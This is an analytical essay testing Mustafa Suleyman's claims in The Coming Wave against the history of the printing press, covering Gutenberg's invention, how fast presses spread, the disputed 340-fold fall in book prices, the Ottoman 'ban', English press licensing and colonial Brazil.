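# The Gutenberg printing press in Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave: does technology always spread?

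## What Suleyman argues and how he uses the printing press

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar, is a book about artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the engineering of new or redesigned organisms. Drawing largely on history, Suleyman argues that useful technologies have nearly always become cheaper and spread, so there is little reason to expect anyone to hold these two back. One example he returns to is the printing press that Johannes Gutenberg built in the German city of Mainz around 1450.

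Suleyman has spent his career building the technology he warns about. In 2010 he founded DeepMind, a London AI company, with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. After a decade there he became a vice president at Google, then co-founded Inflection AI, and he now runs Microsoft AI. His co-author, Bhaskar, is a writer and publisher who spent two years as a consultant writer in residence at DeepMind. Suleyman narrates the book in the first person and admits that his background inclines him to see the world through technology.

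### What Gutenberg built

Printing is older than Gutenberg. The first printed texts most likely came from China, where, according to UCLA's coursebook on the history of the book, printers used characters cut into separate wooden blocks or a whole text cut into one. Gutenberg contributed a system for making reusable metal letters in bulk. In the method that became standard, a craftsman cut a letter in relief on the end of a steel punch and struck it into softer metal, leaving a hollow image of the letter. This hollow went at the bottom of a small hand mould, and each time a caster filled the mould with molten metal, he made another identical piece of type. A compositor arranged the pieces, known as movable type, into pages and returned them to their case after printing, ready for the next job. Water-based ink did not work for printing from metal, so Gutenberg developed an oil-based ink that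 bonded better with the type, and he adapted his screw press from those of winemakers, papermakers and linen workers, as Perlego's *Johannes Gutenberg* describes. He also needed contracts for good linen paper and a lot of money. Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023) puts the cost of the press at 1,600 guilders. He used it to print a Bible of 1,282 pages, in about 180 copies according to Clemson University's *Medieval (about 476AD-1600's)*.

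### The book's terms

A general-purpose technology has many uses, spreads through most of an economy and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and the IMF (2025) considers AI likely to be another. In chapter 2, Suleyman cites a study that found only twenty-four in all of human history, including the printing press (quoted in esse, 2025, *The Coming Wave(2023)*). He dates seven to the ten thousand years before 1000 BCE, six to the years from 1700 to 1900 and seven to the last century. That leaves at most four, including the printing press, for the twenty-seven centuries between 1000 BCE and 1700.

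Suleyman uses "wave" to mean the worldwide spread of a generation of technology built on a new general-purpose technology. He usually calls the spread itself "proliferation", in which a technology reaches more users and places as it gets cheaper and easier to use. Economic historians call this "diffusion".

Containment is the most important term here, and Suleyman uses it in a hard sense and a soft one. In the glossary, Suleyman and Bhaskar define it as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially close down a technology. In Chapter 3 he extends this to stopping a technology from spreading in the first place. But in the extracts from that chapter in Principus' *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*, he also says that in most cases he means the capability to stop a particular use, change the direction of research or keep harmful actors out. A king who allowed presses in only three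 towns would have failed to contain the press in the hard sense, but may well have succeeded in the soft one. Suleyman tends to apply the hard sense when he judges past efforts. He says the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was not "containment proper" because it did not stop a whole wave of general-purpose technology.

Suleyman calls technology's tendency to spread widely and to have effects that nobody can predict or control "the containment problem." This combines two separate claims, since a technology could spread everywhere with quite predictable effects, or stay in a few hands and still have effects nobody predicted. Suleyman uses printing as an example of both, in different chapters.

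### The argument

Suleyman does not number his steps, but in order they run like this:

1. Almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and spreads.
2. Attempts to resist such technologies fail in the long run.
3. AI is a technology of this kind, and four features make it harder to contain than earlier ones.

Conclusion: containing AI looks impossible.

For premise 1, Suleyman and Bhaskar write that nearly every foundational technology, from pickaxes to planes, has followed "a single, seemingly immutable law". In chapter 2 they explain this as a loop between demand and cost. People want a useful thing, makers compete to supply it, the price falls, more people buy it, and the larger market pays for the next improvement. Their first example is the car. Carl Benz, who in 1886 patented what many regard as the first proper car, had sold 69 vehicles by 1893 and 1,709 by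 1900. Then Henry Ford's Model T and the assembly line brought the price down, and the world now has some 2 billion combustion engines. For lighting, they cite the economist William Nordhaus, who calculated that the labour needed to buy fifty-four minutes of good light in the eighteenth century now buys more than fifty years of it.

It is hard to tell how strong this claim is because Suleyman's wording varies. He hedges with "almost" and "seemingly". In the passages that esse copied, he calls proliferation "technology's historical default", and people can override a default with enough effort. But in the Principus extracts, he says technology has a "clear, inevitable trajectory". He grants that the story of any single technology depends on chance, local institutions and much else, and claims a regularity only in the broader view.

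The list also has a selection problem. A technology is called "general-purpose" only if it has spread through an economy, so a list of twenty-four such technologies could not include one that failed to spread. The list therefore gives premise 1 little support. A close look at how a particular technology spread, what it cost and who obstructed it could support the premise. Printing is a good candidate because kings and popes were among those who obstructed it.

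Premise 2 allows that people resist technology, and Chapter 3 discusses this resistance at length. survival8's *The Real Problem Isn’t Invention. It’s Containment (Ch3)* (2026), a blogger's summary, mentions guilds that smashed machines, Japan's isolation, China's rejection of Western technology and the Ottoman Empire's delay of the press. Suleyman says the resisters lost because demand overwhelmed them. He adds that technologies are ideas, and nobody can uninvent an idea or block it indefinitely. The word "indefinitely" makes the premise rather easy to satisfy, because a ban that held for a century and then collapsed would count as a failure, even though most of the people who lived under it would never have seen it fail.

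The big exception is nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have. Suleyman attributes their limited spread to a deliberate policy of non-proliferation among the nuclear powers and to the weapons' cost and complexity. According to survival8, he also cites luck. He does not think this exception shows that technology in general can be contained. Nuclear weapons are expensive, hard to build and obviously terrifying, whereas millions of people want a general-purpose technology for ordinary reasons.

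Premise 3 is that AI belongs on the list and is worse than the other technologies on it. Suleyman and Bhaskar name four features of the coming wave. Asymmetry means that a small actor can badly hurt a much larger one. Hyper-evolution is very fast improvement and branching into new areas. They use "omni-use" instead of "dual use", the usual term for technologies with both civilian and military applications, because they think AI has far more than two kinds of use. Autonomy means that systems increasingly act without a person directing each step. Suleyman sees all this as driven by incentives that no single actor controls: rivalry between states, the prospect of enormous profit, and a research culture of sharing results.

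The history of printing cannot support the four features directly. A press could print any text, which made it omni-use in a sense, and a single pamphleteer could challenge a powerful bishop, but no press could run itself or design a better one. Printing therefore serves as a kind of lower bound in the argument: if rulers could not hold back a heavy machine that needed paper, metal and a crew, they will do worse with software. This follows only if every difference between the two technologies makes software harder to control, and Suleyman himself describes one that does not. In a passage among Goodreads' *The Coming Wave Quotes*, he observes that NVIDIA designs most of the cutting-edge AI chips, that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and that TSMC gets its chip-making machinery from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Early printers did not depend on any such chain of sole suppliers.

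### Why containment "must be possible"

Chapter 1 is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" but ends with the statement that containment "must be possible". Chapter 13 uses the second phrase as its title. The "must" expresses a need, as in "a parachute must open", so the two statements don't contradict each other.

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that containment is needed because of what they call the dilemma. If powerful technologies spread freely, somebody will eventually cause a catastrophe with them, perhaps an engineered pandemic. If governments try to prevent this by watching everyone constantly, they create a surveillance state. Suleyman also rejects giving the technologies up, because he thinks we need their benefits and that technologically stagnant societies tend to collapse. That leaves a "narrow path" between openness and closure, which requires some form of containment.

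The charge of fatalism is mostly wrong about Suleyman's attitude. He writes that he would like nothing better than for someone to prove him wrong, and chapter 14 sets out ten steps toward containment. In a summary for the Next Big Idea Club, a book-recommendation service, Bhaskar and Suleyman describe the steps as concentric layers. The inner layers are technical safety measures and audits. The next are choke points in the supply chain, which would give regulators more time, followed by government licensing, international treaties and social movements. The aim is also more modest than the hard definition of containment suggests. In another of the Goodreads quotations, Suleyman says the urgent task is not to stop the wave but "to sculpt it".

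The charge is stronger against his logic. The ten steps could work only if the law of proliferation is a tendency rather than an immutable law. A reviewer for Raspberry Pi Official Magazine made much the same complaint, that Suleyman dismisses containment at the start and offers it as the solution at the end. The kinder reading, which is probably right, takes the word "seemingly" seriously. Suleyman does say that when technology fails people, the failure is not intrinsic to it and depends on the institutions around it. On this reading, the past is evidence of how hard containment is, but no number of failed bans could prove it impossible, so the historical chapters do not settle the matter.

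### Three uses of the printing press

Suleyman uses printing in chapter 2 as an example of rapid spread. survival8's *The Default Setting of Technology Is To Spread (Ch2)* (2026) reports that the number of presses grew from one to a thousand within fifty years, and Clemson University's textbook also reports over a thousand at work by 1500. The Goodreads page quotes Suleyman as writing that the press "caused a 340-fold decrease in the price of a book", which in turn drove more adoption and demand. This is the loop described in premise 1. The price figure is less certain, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* finds a steep fall in price after the invention but an ambiguous longer-term trend.

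The two numbers also measure different things, the number of presses and the price of printed books. Premise 1 is that the technology itself gets cheaper and easier to use. The price of a book is at best indirect evidence for that, because a reader in 1500 could buy a printed book for much less than a manuscript without being any closer to owning a press. The distinction also matters for containment, because a ruler who wants to control printing can go after the printers, who are far fewer than the readers.

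Chapter 3 discusses the unintended effects of inventions. Suleyman (2023) writes in *Technology’s unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?*, an extract from the chapter, that "Gutenberg just wanted to make money printing Bibles." He says the press nevertheless catalysed the Scientific Revolution and the Reformation and became the greatest threat the Catholic Church had ever faced. His other examples are Thomas Edison, who meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and was horrified when they wanted music, and Alfred Nobel, who intended his explosives for mines and railways. Suleyman calls the worst of these cases "revenge effects", consequences that contradict the original purpose.

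Printing fits the looser idea of an unintended consequence better than it fits revenge. The Reformation did not conflict with the aim of making money from Bibles and, if anything, helped the trade. Gutenberg himself lost control in a more ordinary way. In 1456, just as the business began to look like a success, his investor Johann Fust foreclosed on the loan and took over the business, according to Revolutions in Communication's *The Divine Art* (2023). Suleyman also makes the larger claim that the press catalysed two of the great upheavals of European history, but he gives it one sentence and no argument. Even if the claim is entirely right, it supports only the half of the containment problem that concerns unpredictable effects. It does not show that nobody could have limited the press, since the Church might have failed to foresee Luther and still have had the power to close printing shops.

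Premise 2 needs a case in which somebody tried to stop printing, and Suleyman uses the Ottoman Empire. Captain Brad Worley, reviewing the book in Air University's *The Coming Wave*, describes the example as a thwarted attempt to restrict the press, aimed at Arabic writing. SuperSummary's *The Coming Wave*, a study guide, pairs the press with the mechanical loom as Suleyman's evidence that even powerful states usually fail at containment. The example depends on what the sultans did, which historians dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) includes the abstract of an essay arguing that the surviving sources do not support the story of a ban. If there was no ban, the case is not one of failed containment. If a ban held for generations before giving way, the case fits premise 2 as Suleyman words it, but it is an awkward precedent for his conclusion about AI, where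 even a twenty-year delay would be very valuable.

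## How far and fast printing spread, and how much cheaper books became

By 1500, fifty years after Gutenberg's first press, 205 European towns had one. The economist Dittmar (2011) counted them in *Information Technology and Economic Change* by combining the British Library's catalogue of fifteenth-century books with two older histories of printing. His count is more reliable than Suleyman's figure of a thousand presses, because records of how many presses were at work survive for only a small share of towns.

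The 205 towns with a press were only 11% of the 1,811 historic towns Dittmar lists in the same countries. Italy had 56 printing towns, Germany 40, France 39 and England 3. But printers favoured big towns, and among towns with known populations, those with presses held 58% of the inhabitants. Printing continued to spread after 1500. Dittmar (2015), in *New media, competition and growth*, traces more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600.

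### How the craft left Mainz

In the 1450s only a few men in Mainz knew how to print with movable type. The hard part was making the metal, which had to be strong, free of pores and able to keep its shape as it cooled. Printers used a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and kept the recipe secret. Gutenberg had been guarding his methods since his earlier experiments in Strasbourg. When one of his first partners died there, Gutenberg sent a servant to the man's house to take a press apart and destroy the evidence of their work before the heirs could take it. The first known printed instructions for making type appeared in 1540, in Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia*.

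Until then the knowledge travelled with workers. Almost all the printers who set up presses across Europe before 1500 were Germans, and most had been apprentices of Gutenberg and his partners or had learned from those apprentices. Some may have improved the technique. Dittmar cites a computer analysis that found hundreds of different versions of each letter in a papal bull Gutenberg printed in 1456. Gutenberg may therefore have cast only a few letters at a time, and later printers may have worked out how to cast them in bulk.

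There was plenty of demand for books from merchants, lawyers, officials, doctors and teachers, and schoolbooks were especially profitable. The first known printed mathematics text, the Treviso Arithmetic of 1478, taught young men headed for trade, and printers issued hundreds of merchants' manuals between 1480 and 1550. But books were heavy to transport and easily spoiled by damp. In the late 1500s, contracts between printers in Lyon and Poitiers allowed for transport costs that added 20% to a book's price over about 360 kilometres. It was often cheaper to reprint a popular work locally than to import it, so towns had a good reason to want their own presses.

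Setting up a press was expensive. For a printer who could not make type, a full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. Paper was expensive too, and printers recovered their money only as copies sold. Most therefore needed a backer, and some wandered from town to town looking for one. Luck also played a large part in where presses appeared. Paris, for example, got its first press because two professors at the Sorbonne wanted one.

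Even good printers could fail, as Gutenberg did when his investor Fust foreclosed. By 1472, printers in Venice found it easier to make books than to sell them. Historians of Venice often call this a crisis of overproduction, but Dondi (2020), in *From the Corpus Iuris to ‘psalterioli da puti’, on Parchment, Bound, Gilt*, thinks "crisis" is the wrong word and describes a stage at which printers could produce in bulk but had no trade network to reach buyers outside their own circle.

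In 1500, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press. Towns without one included the ports of Marseilles, Bordeaux, Dublin and Bremen, and inland centres such as Lille and Arras. Hardly any laws or guild rules restricted printing at this stage, so scarce skill, scarce capital and chance better explain the gaps. Suleyman's loop was evidently slow to reach some rich places. It did reach them eventually, or at least being near Mainz no longer made a town more likely to get a press, among German-speaking towns that still had none in 1517.

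Output grew faster than the number of towns. The economic historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated that Western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century, as Our World in Data reports. For printed books, they counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied by an assumed average print run, which rises from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500. They made no allowance for editions that have vanished completely, so the printed totals are probably too low. The manuscript totals are less certain because they start from a sample of surviving manuscripts and rely on many corrections. Even with a large error in either total, the increase would still be huge.

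### Did presses make cities grow?

Dittmar collected his data to answer a different question, whether printing made cities richer. Wage and income figures for the period are scarce, so he used population as a proxy. His main finding is that cities with presses before 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities.

Printers may have chosen cities that were about to grow quickly anyway. To account for this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a city got a press but has no other connection to its later growth. The secret of printing spread through people who knew it, so cities closer to Mainz were more likely to get a press early. These cities had not grown faster before 1500 and were no more likely to have a university in 1450. If they grew faster after 1500, the press is a plausible reason. Dittmar ran the same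 test with distance from Venice, Amsterdam, London and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect.

A direct comparison, with controls for things like ports and universities, gives printing cities an advantage of about 20 percentage points over the century. An instrumental-variable estimate gives 78 points, but its standard error implies a 95% range from about 1 to over 200. The advantage also came mostly from ports. Among inland cities in one of Dittmar's samples, it was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only 16 ports in that sample had early presses. Other economists, including Gregory Clark, have found no effect of printing on productivity in the economy as a whole. Printing probably helped some trading cities a good deal, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

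The growth result matters for premise 1 mainly because it suggests why people wanted presses. It also depends on printing not having reached every town, since Dittmar compared towns that had presses with towns that didn't.

### Where the 340-fold figure comes from

Suleyman claims that the press cut the price of a book 340-fold, a figure that comes from one printing job in Florence. If true, the claim would be the most dramatic evidence for premise 1.

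The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, quoted by AI Impacts, writes that in 1483 the Ripoli Press charged three florins per quinterno, a gathering of sheets, for "setting up and printing" a translation of Plato's *Dialogues*. A scribe might have charged one florin per quinterno to copy the same work, but would have produced one copy, while the press produced 1,025. An older version of Our World in Data's books page uses these figures to calculate that the cost per book fell by a factor of 341. AI Impacts repeats the result, in one place as a "340-fold decrease". The current version of the page, Roser and Ritchie's *Books* (2023), no longer includes the comparison.

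Suleyman's number almost certainly comes from this division, but it is unclear how it reached him. The *Select bibliography* in The Coming Wave lists Eisenstein's book and neither website, so he may have worked directly from the book. However, Eisenstein gives the charges without the ratio, and a select bibliography could easily leave out a web page.

The 342-fold difference is calculated correctly, but it compares two different kinds of charge. Three florins spread over 1,025 copies is about 0.003 florins each, and one florin divided by that is 342. The scribe's florin paid for a copy that already had a buyer, while the three florins were the charge to whoever ordered the printed edition. A reader buying one printed copy also had to cover paper, transport, the bookseller's margin and the copies that nobody bought.

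The ratio also depends on the print run. Setting the type costs the same for one copy or a thousand, so a long run makes each copy look very cheap. Ripoli's 1,025 was about twice the average run that Buringh and van Zanden assume for 1500. If the press had charged the same three florins for 100 copies, the ratio would have been 33. (It would probably have charged somewhat less, since 100 copies need less work at the press, so 33 is a little harsh.)

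Then there is paper. Eisenstein's passage mentions setting up and printing and says nothing about it, so the customer may have paid for it separately. Both methods need paper, and adding the same amount to both sides shrinks the ratio. If p is the cost of paper for one copy of a quinterno and n is the number of copies, then

ratio = (1 + p) ÷ (3/n + p)

The paper costs below are assumptions, there only to show how sensitive the result is.

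| Paper per copy, in florins | 1,025 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 342-fold | 33-fold |
| 0.01 | 78-fold | 25-fold |
| 0.1 | 11-fold | 8-fold |

With paper at 0.1 florins, the ratio could not exceed 11 even with an infinite print run, because the printer would still have to buy paper for every copy. That price may well be too high for a few sheets, but at a tenth of it the ratio is still less than a quarter of Suleyman's. So the Ripoli job shows that printing made it vastly cheaper to put words on an extra sheet of paper, but not how much the price of a book fell.

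### What buyers paid

Actual prices fell a lot, but by far less than 340-fold. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, studied printing firms and their output across European cities between 1454 and 1600. In a summary for LSE, they report that the raw price of books fell by 2.4% a year for over a hundred years after Gutenberg, which compounds to about 11-fold in a century. Part of this came from changes in the books themselves. After adjusting for content, formatting and illustrations, they put the fall at 1.7% a year, or between 5- and 6-fold in a century. A 340-fold fall would take about 240 years at the raw rate and about 340 years at the adjusted rate.

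National price series give smaller falls over shorter periods. According to Dittmar, Van Zanden estimates that real book prices in the Netherlands fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and Clark finds a 75% fall in England between 1450 and 1530. The English baseline is weak because Clark had only 32 price quotes from before 1450, for manuscripts of very different size and quality, according to AI Impacts. Clark also divides a craftsman's wage by the price of a book, and on that measure books became 20 times more affordable over two centuries.

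The Venetian bookseller Francesco de Madiis sold about 25,000 printed books between May 1484 and January 1488 and recorded the prices in a ledger. Dondi counts 6,950 sales, of which 5,915 came to less than one gold ducat, then worth 124 soldi. About 1,160 came to 10 soldi or less. A copy of Cicero's letters cost 4 florins in Rome in 1468. Less than twenty years later, an equivalent book cost 40 soldi in de Madiis's shop, roughly a tenth of the earlier price.

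Some of Dondi's other examples show even larger price falls. In 1461 a Venetian monastery paid 18 ducats for a guide to church services printed in Mainz on parchment, and de Madiis sold a later edition, printed on paper, for 50 soldi. That is a 45-fold fall at the ledger's exchange rate, but much of the saving came from using paper, which was cheaper than parchment.

Dondi's evidence shows that printed books still cost as much as manuscripts in the 1460s. Prices dropped in the 1470s, fell much further in the 1480s and were still falling in the 1490s, as printers built up an international trade, so the invention alone did not make books cheap. Dondi uses the ledger to argue against economic historians who say that early printed books remained luxuries. Labourers could not afford Justinian's law code, but they probably didn't want it, and they could afford the psalters and primers they did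 want.

Competition caused much of the fall in book prices. Dittmar and Seabold find that prices in a city fell by 25% when one more printing firm entered, and by more when its entry ended a monopoly. This is good evidence for the competitive part of Suleyman's loop.

The evidence that the larger market then funded further improvements is weaker. Printing technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800. By van Zanden's figures, Dutch book prices fell over those three centuries from about a third of their level before Gutenberg to about a sixth, and English prices stopped falling by about 1530. Dittmar and Seabold's broader European data show a longer decline, so when it slowed is debatable. Little evidence suggests that the press itself became cheap, since the estimate that the equipment cost four to ten years' wages is from the early 1500s, more than half a century after Gutenberg started.

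Printing therefore supports a modest form of premise 1. The technology spread widely within a few generations, and books became several times cheaper. The example does not support the claim that costs fall several hundredfold, or that each fall in price leads to another.

### The press, the printers and the market

Historians also disagree about how much of what followed was due to the press. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, first published in 1979, Eisenstein treats the press as a cause of change. She argues that print let scholars compare and combine texts as they never could before, and that the printer's workshop brought scholars together with merchants and mechanics. Eisenstein (1980) accepts that sceptics have good reason to fear exaggerating the break with the manuscript age, but thinks they overlook the danger of underestimating it.

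Eisenstein had emphasized print's "fixity", the way it kept a text stable across many copies. In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), the historian Adrian Johns replied that fixity was not inherent in the press. Early printed books were full of errors and piracies, and readers came to trust them only because printers, booksellers and learned societies worked to make them trustworthy. When the two debated in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, Eisenstein continued to compare print with hand copying. A bad printed edition could mislead a thousand readers, she argued, but they had much the same text and could correct it together.

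Eisenstein and Johns are partly answering different questions. Eisenstein asks what changed when presses replaced scribes, while Johns asks why print worked as it did in particular places once it had arrived. Dittmar and Seabold provide evidence on Johns's question, finding that the number of competing printers in a city predicts what those printers published. Protestant ideas spread more where several firms were competing just before Luther's protest of 1517, and more competition in business publishing brought more books on arithmetic and accounting.

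Competition might have been a result of local demand for such books, so the researchers also looked at what happened when printers died. A printer's death changes the local market but has little to do with how many Protestants live there, and they still found the same relationships. This supports Johns to the extent that two cities with the same machine could get quite different results. It does not refute Eisenstein, since without the press there would have been no printers to compete.

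## Whether rulers, churches and guilds managed to limit printing

Premise 2 is that attempts to resist a useful technology fail in the long run. Whether this holds for printing depends on what somebody was trying to stop. Rulers could try to keep presses out of a country, limit their number and location, control what printers published, or control the effects of books, such as heresy or revolt, by punishing people afterwards or answering them in print. A ruler might manage one of these and fail at another. For example, a ruler could keep out presses but still face a flood of imported books, or fail to limit the number of presses but find little to object to in what they printed.

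### The Ottoman Empire

In "Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?" (2017), Kathryn Schwartz reports finding no text of the two decrees said to have banned printing in the Ottoman Empire. In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned it in 1485 on pain of death, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Schwartz went looking for the decrees because she had seen many Ottoman decrees but never one banning print. The historian Blair (2023), who taught her, retraces the search in her *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*. The earliest source for the ban was a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, a priest who knew no Arabic and was sued by another man for publishing that man's travel account without credit. Thevet dates the first decree to 1483 and describes a ban on using printed books rather than on printing them.

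Two later decrees do survive, and neither bans printing. In 1588 Murad III ordered officials to stop people seizing the stock of two European merchants who imported printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. In 1727 Ahmed III gave İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Transylvania, permission to print. Between these decrees, Count Luigi Marsigli, who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, denied that any law prohibited printing. He thought the Turks were protecting the livelihoods of their copyists, whose number he put at 90,000. Schwartz thinks the story of a ban lasted because it suited European scholars, who wanted to explain what she calls, in the abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted, "their sense of Ottoman inadequacy."

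The missing decrees don't settle the matter. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, point out that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so a real ban from 1485 would probably be missing too. Some evidence also supports a narrower restriction. The sixteenth-century French traveller Nicolas de Nicolay wrote that Jewish refugees printed in Istanbul in several languages but had no permission to print in Turkish or Arabic. The blogger Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes this passage and concludes that there was a ban "in practical effect". Coşgel and colleagues rely partly on the 1727 decree, in which the sultan hopes that printing will be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". Such figurative wording is weak support for a legal argument. Still, Müteferrika evidently thought he needed permission, and it came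 with conditions. He could print dictionaries, history, medicine, astronomy and geography, but no theology or religious law, and scholars had to check the proofs.

The printing press did reach the Ottoman Empire. Jewish printers from Spain published their first book in Istanbul in 1493, an Armenian press followed in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627, according to Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)*. The Jesuits had the Greek press closed within a year. At most, the sultans limited printing in Arabic script. This would have been an easy way to control content, because an inspector can see which alphabet a printer uses without reading the book.

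Coşgel and colleagues explain why a ruler might want such a limit even though printing would make his subjects richer. Suppose θ measures how productively people may use a new technology, from 1 (not at all) up to some best use θ*. Output grows in proportion to θ. The share the ruler can collect in tax changes with e^(γθ), where γ is negative if the technology weakens whoever persuades people that he deserves their taxes. His revenue is then proportional to

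θ × e^(γθ)

For negative γ, this peaks at θ = −1/γ. If the peak lies beyond θ*, the ruler leaves the technology free. If it lies between 1 and θ*, he allows some uses and forbids others. If it lies below 1, he bans the technology. With the illustrative values γ = −0.5 and θ* = 4, the ruler does best at θ = 2, where he collects 21% more than under a ban. Under complete freedom he would collect 11% less than under a ban, although his subjects would produce four times as much.

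Coşgel and colleagues argue that the sultans drew much of their legitimacy from religious scholars, whose authority rested on teaching in person and would have been undermined by cheap books. European kings depended less on the Church by 1450, and universities had already broken its hold on book production. By the eighteenth century the Ottoman scholars had lost much of their reputation and provincial notables had become another source of support, so a sultan could allow a press with less risk to his legitimacy. The theory also fits the Ottomans' quick adoption of firearms, which explanations based on religious conservatism do not. Its weakness is that nobody has measured how much legitimacy a sultan would have lost by allowing printing. Coşgel and colleagues infer that loss from the same restriction they use it to explain.

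Another explanation is that few people wanted printed books in Turkish. Müteferrika's press printed 17 works between 1729 and 1742, with 12,500 copies in total. Sales were poor, and the business closed soon after his death. The next owner also lost money and agreed to print more only if the state paid. This evidence is weaker because Müteferrika could not print religious books, which were probably the largest market and remained off limits until 1802. But even in the decade after 1831, Coşgel and colleagues count only 60 religious titles among 278. The most likely explanation is a combination of weak demand and some barrier to printing in Arabic script. The empire is therefore a poor example of demand overcoming a ban, since sales were poor even after the sultan gave permission.

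### The same story as a warning about AI

Suleyman uses the Ottoman ban on printing to show that bans fail, but others use it to show that they do terrible damage. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI in the United Arab Emirates, told Fortune (2023) that the Middle East "overregulated" the press and banned it for 200 years after calligraphers complained to the sultan. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, cited Ottoman and Catholic resistance to printing at a Paris technology fair when he accused companies such as Anthropic of lobbying against open-source AI. LeCun does accept some regulation. According to TechCentral.ie, he objects to "blocking the spread of knowledge", not to safety.

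If Schwartz is right, neither the warning nor Suleyman's example holds up. If the sultans did restrict Arabic type, the restriction held for more than two centuries, but it is hard to tell how much harm it did and how much came from weak demand. Al Olama's claim about calligraphers has some basis in Marsigli's account of copyists, but Marsigli mentioned them to explain why there was no printing even though it wasn't prohibited.

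The delay may well have harmed the Ottoman lands. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* argues that late adoption of the press held back education and skills there. But that harm would have come from the lack of printing, whatever the reason for it. Al Olama and LeCun need evidence that regulation caused the delay before they can use it as a warning about regulation.

### England's licensed printers

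Guilds are also blamed for holding back printing. Coşgel and colleagues write that the scribes' guild of Paris delayed printing there by 20 years. Printing took about that long to reach many large cities anyway, so it is hard to know how much difference the scribes made. The English Stationers' Company was far more successful at limiting printing because its members were printers and booksellers who did not want to abolish the press. Its leading members wanted fewer competitors and the Crown wanted fewer heretical and seditious books, so both benefited from restricting the trade to a small number of known printers.

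Early controls in England worked badly. Printers and booksellers entered only 30 works in the Stationers' Company register in 1585–86, compared with a yearly average of 147 between 1576 and 1640 (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*). An official licenser had approved 13% of the works registered in 1585. A few stationers held royal monopolies on the best-selling books, and poorer printers pirated them. Their unofficial leader, John Wolfe, went to prison in 1582 for claiming that anyone could print any lawful book. The company then bought him off with membership and a share in the monopoly on the ABC and the catechism.

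In 1586 the Star Chamber, a royal court, tried to limit printing presses as well as books. Printers had to register every press and could set up presses only in London, Oxford and Cambridge. Nobody could use a press less than six months old until the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London agreed that enough older ones had gone. The wardens of the Stationers' Company could seize illegal presses and have them sawn up or battered at a forge. In 1637 the court tightened the rules. It capped the number of master printers at twenty, as History of Information reports, and made running an unauthorised press punishable by the pillory and a whipping.

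Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641 but brought back much of the 1637 system in the Licensing Act of 1662, which also allowed printing at York. According to EBSCO, the Act again limited the number of master printers to twenty, not counting those who served the king or the universities. It was in force until 1679 and again from 1685 to 1695. The Star Chamber's decrees and the Act covered 82 of the 109 years between 1586 and 1695, and Parliament made other printing laws during some of the other years.

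Printers, booksellers and writers got round the rules in several ways. When war broke out in central Europe and English readers wanted news of it, printers abroad supplied it. Continental imprints rose from an average of 31 a year before 1621 to 59 in that year, according to figures from the historian Cyndia Clegg cited in Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008). The 1637 decree accordingly outlawed the import of books in English. Roger L'Estrange, who became Surveyor of the Press in 1663, complained that the company's own printers and booksellers were undermining the controls. Other writers avoided print, and Coşgel and colleagues cite research showing that subversive tracts circulated mainly in handwritten copies long after printing arrived. This evaded the controls, but it also suggests that they had some force, because handwritten copies reached far fewer readers.

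The House of Commons let the Licensing Act lapse in 1695, mostly for commercial reasons. The philosopher John Locke had given his friend Edward Clarke, a member of parliament, arguments against it. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) shows that Locke mentioned the liberty to print but directed his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers", which overcharged for badly printed editions of the classics. The Commons also complained of monopoly and restraint of trade. They added that the Act had not achieved its purpose and that the common law could already punish treasonable writing. England then stopped requiring approval of books before publication and relied on punishing authors and printers afterwards. At least two new newspapers, the *Post Boy* and the *Flying Post*, appeared that year, according to Gale.

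Demand for cheaper books helped end the system, as Suleyman would expect, but it took a century and worked through a vote in Parliament. The legal scholar Ali Ekber Cinar, whose research appears in McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), found that influence over English press regulation required both money and a direct connection to the technology. The Stationers had both, which helps explain why the rules protected their income better than they protected the Crown.

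### Portuguese Brazil

Portugal came closest to keeping presses out altogether, in its colony of Brazil. The Portuguese reached Brazil in 1500, and the first official press opened there in 1808. *Early Printing in Brazil* reports "practically no early Brazilian imprints" from the years between. In the mid-eighteenth century Antonio Isidoro da Fonseca printed a few pamphlets in Rio de Janeiro, but a royal order to the colony's judges ended his business and he went back to Lisbon. When he asked in 1750 to return and set up a press, the judge refused with one word, *excusado*, meaning roughly that it was hopeless to ask. Brown University records no other printing establishment in Brazil until the royal press began work on 13 May 1808.

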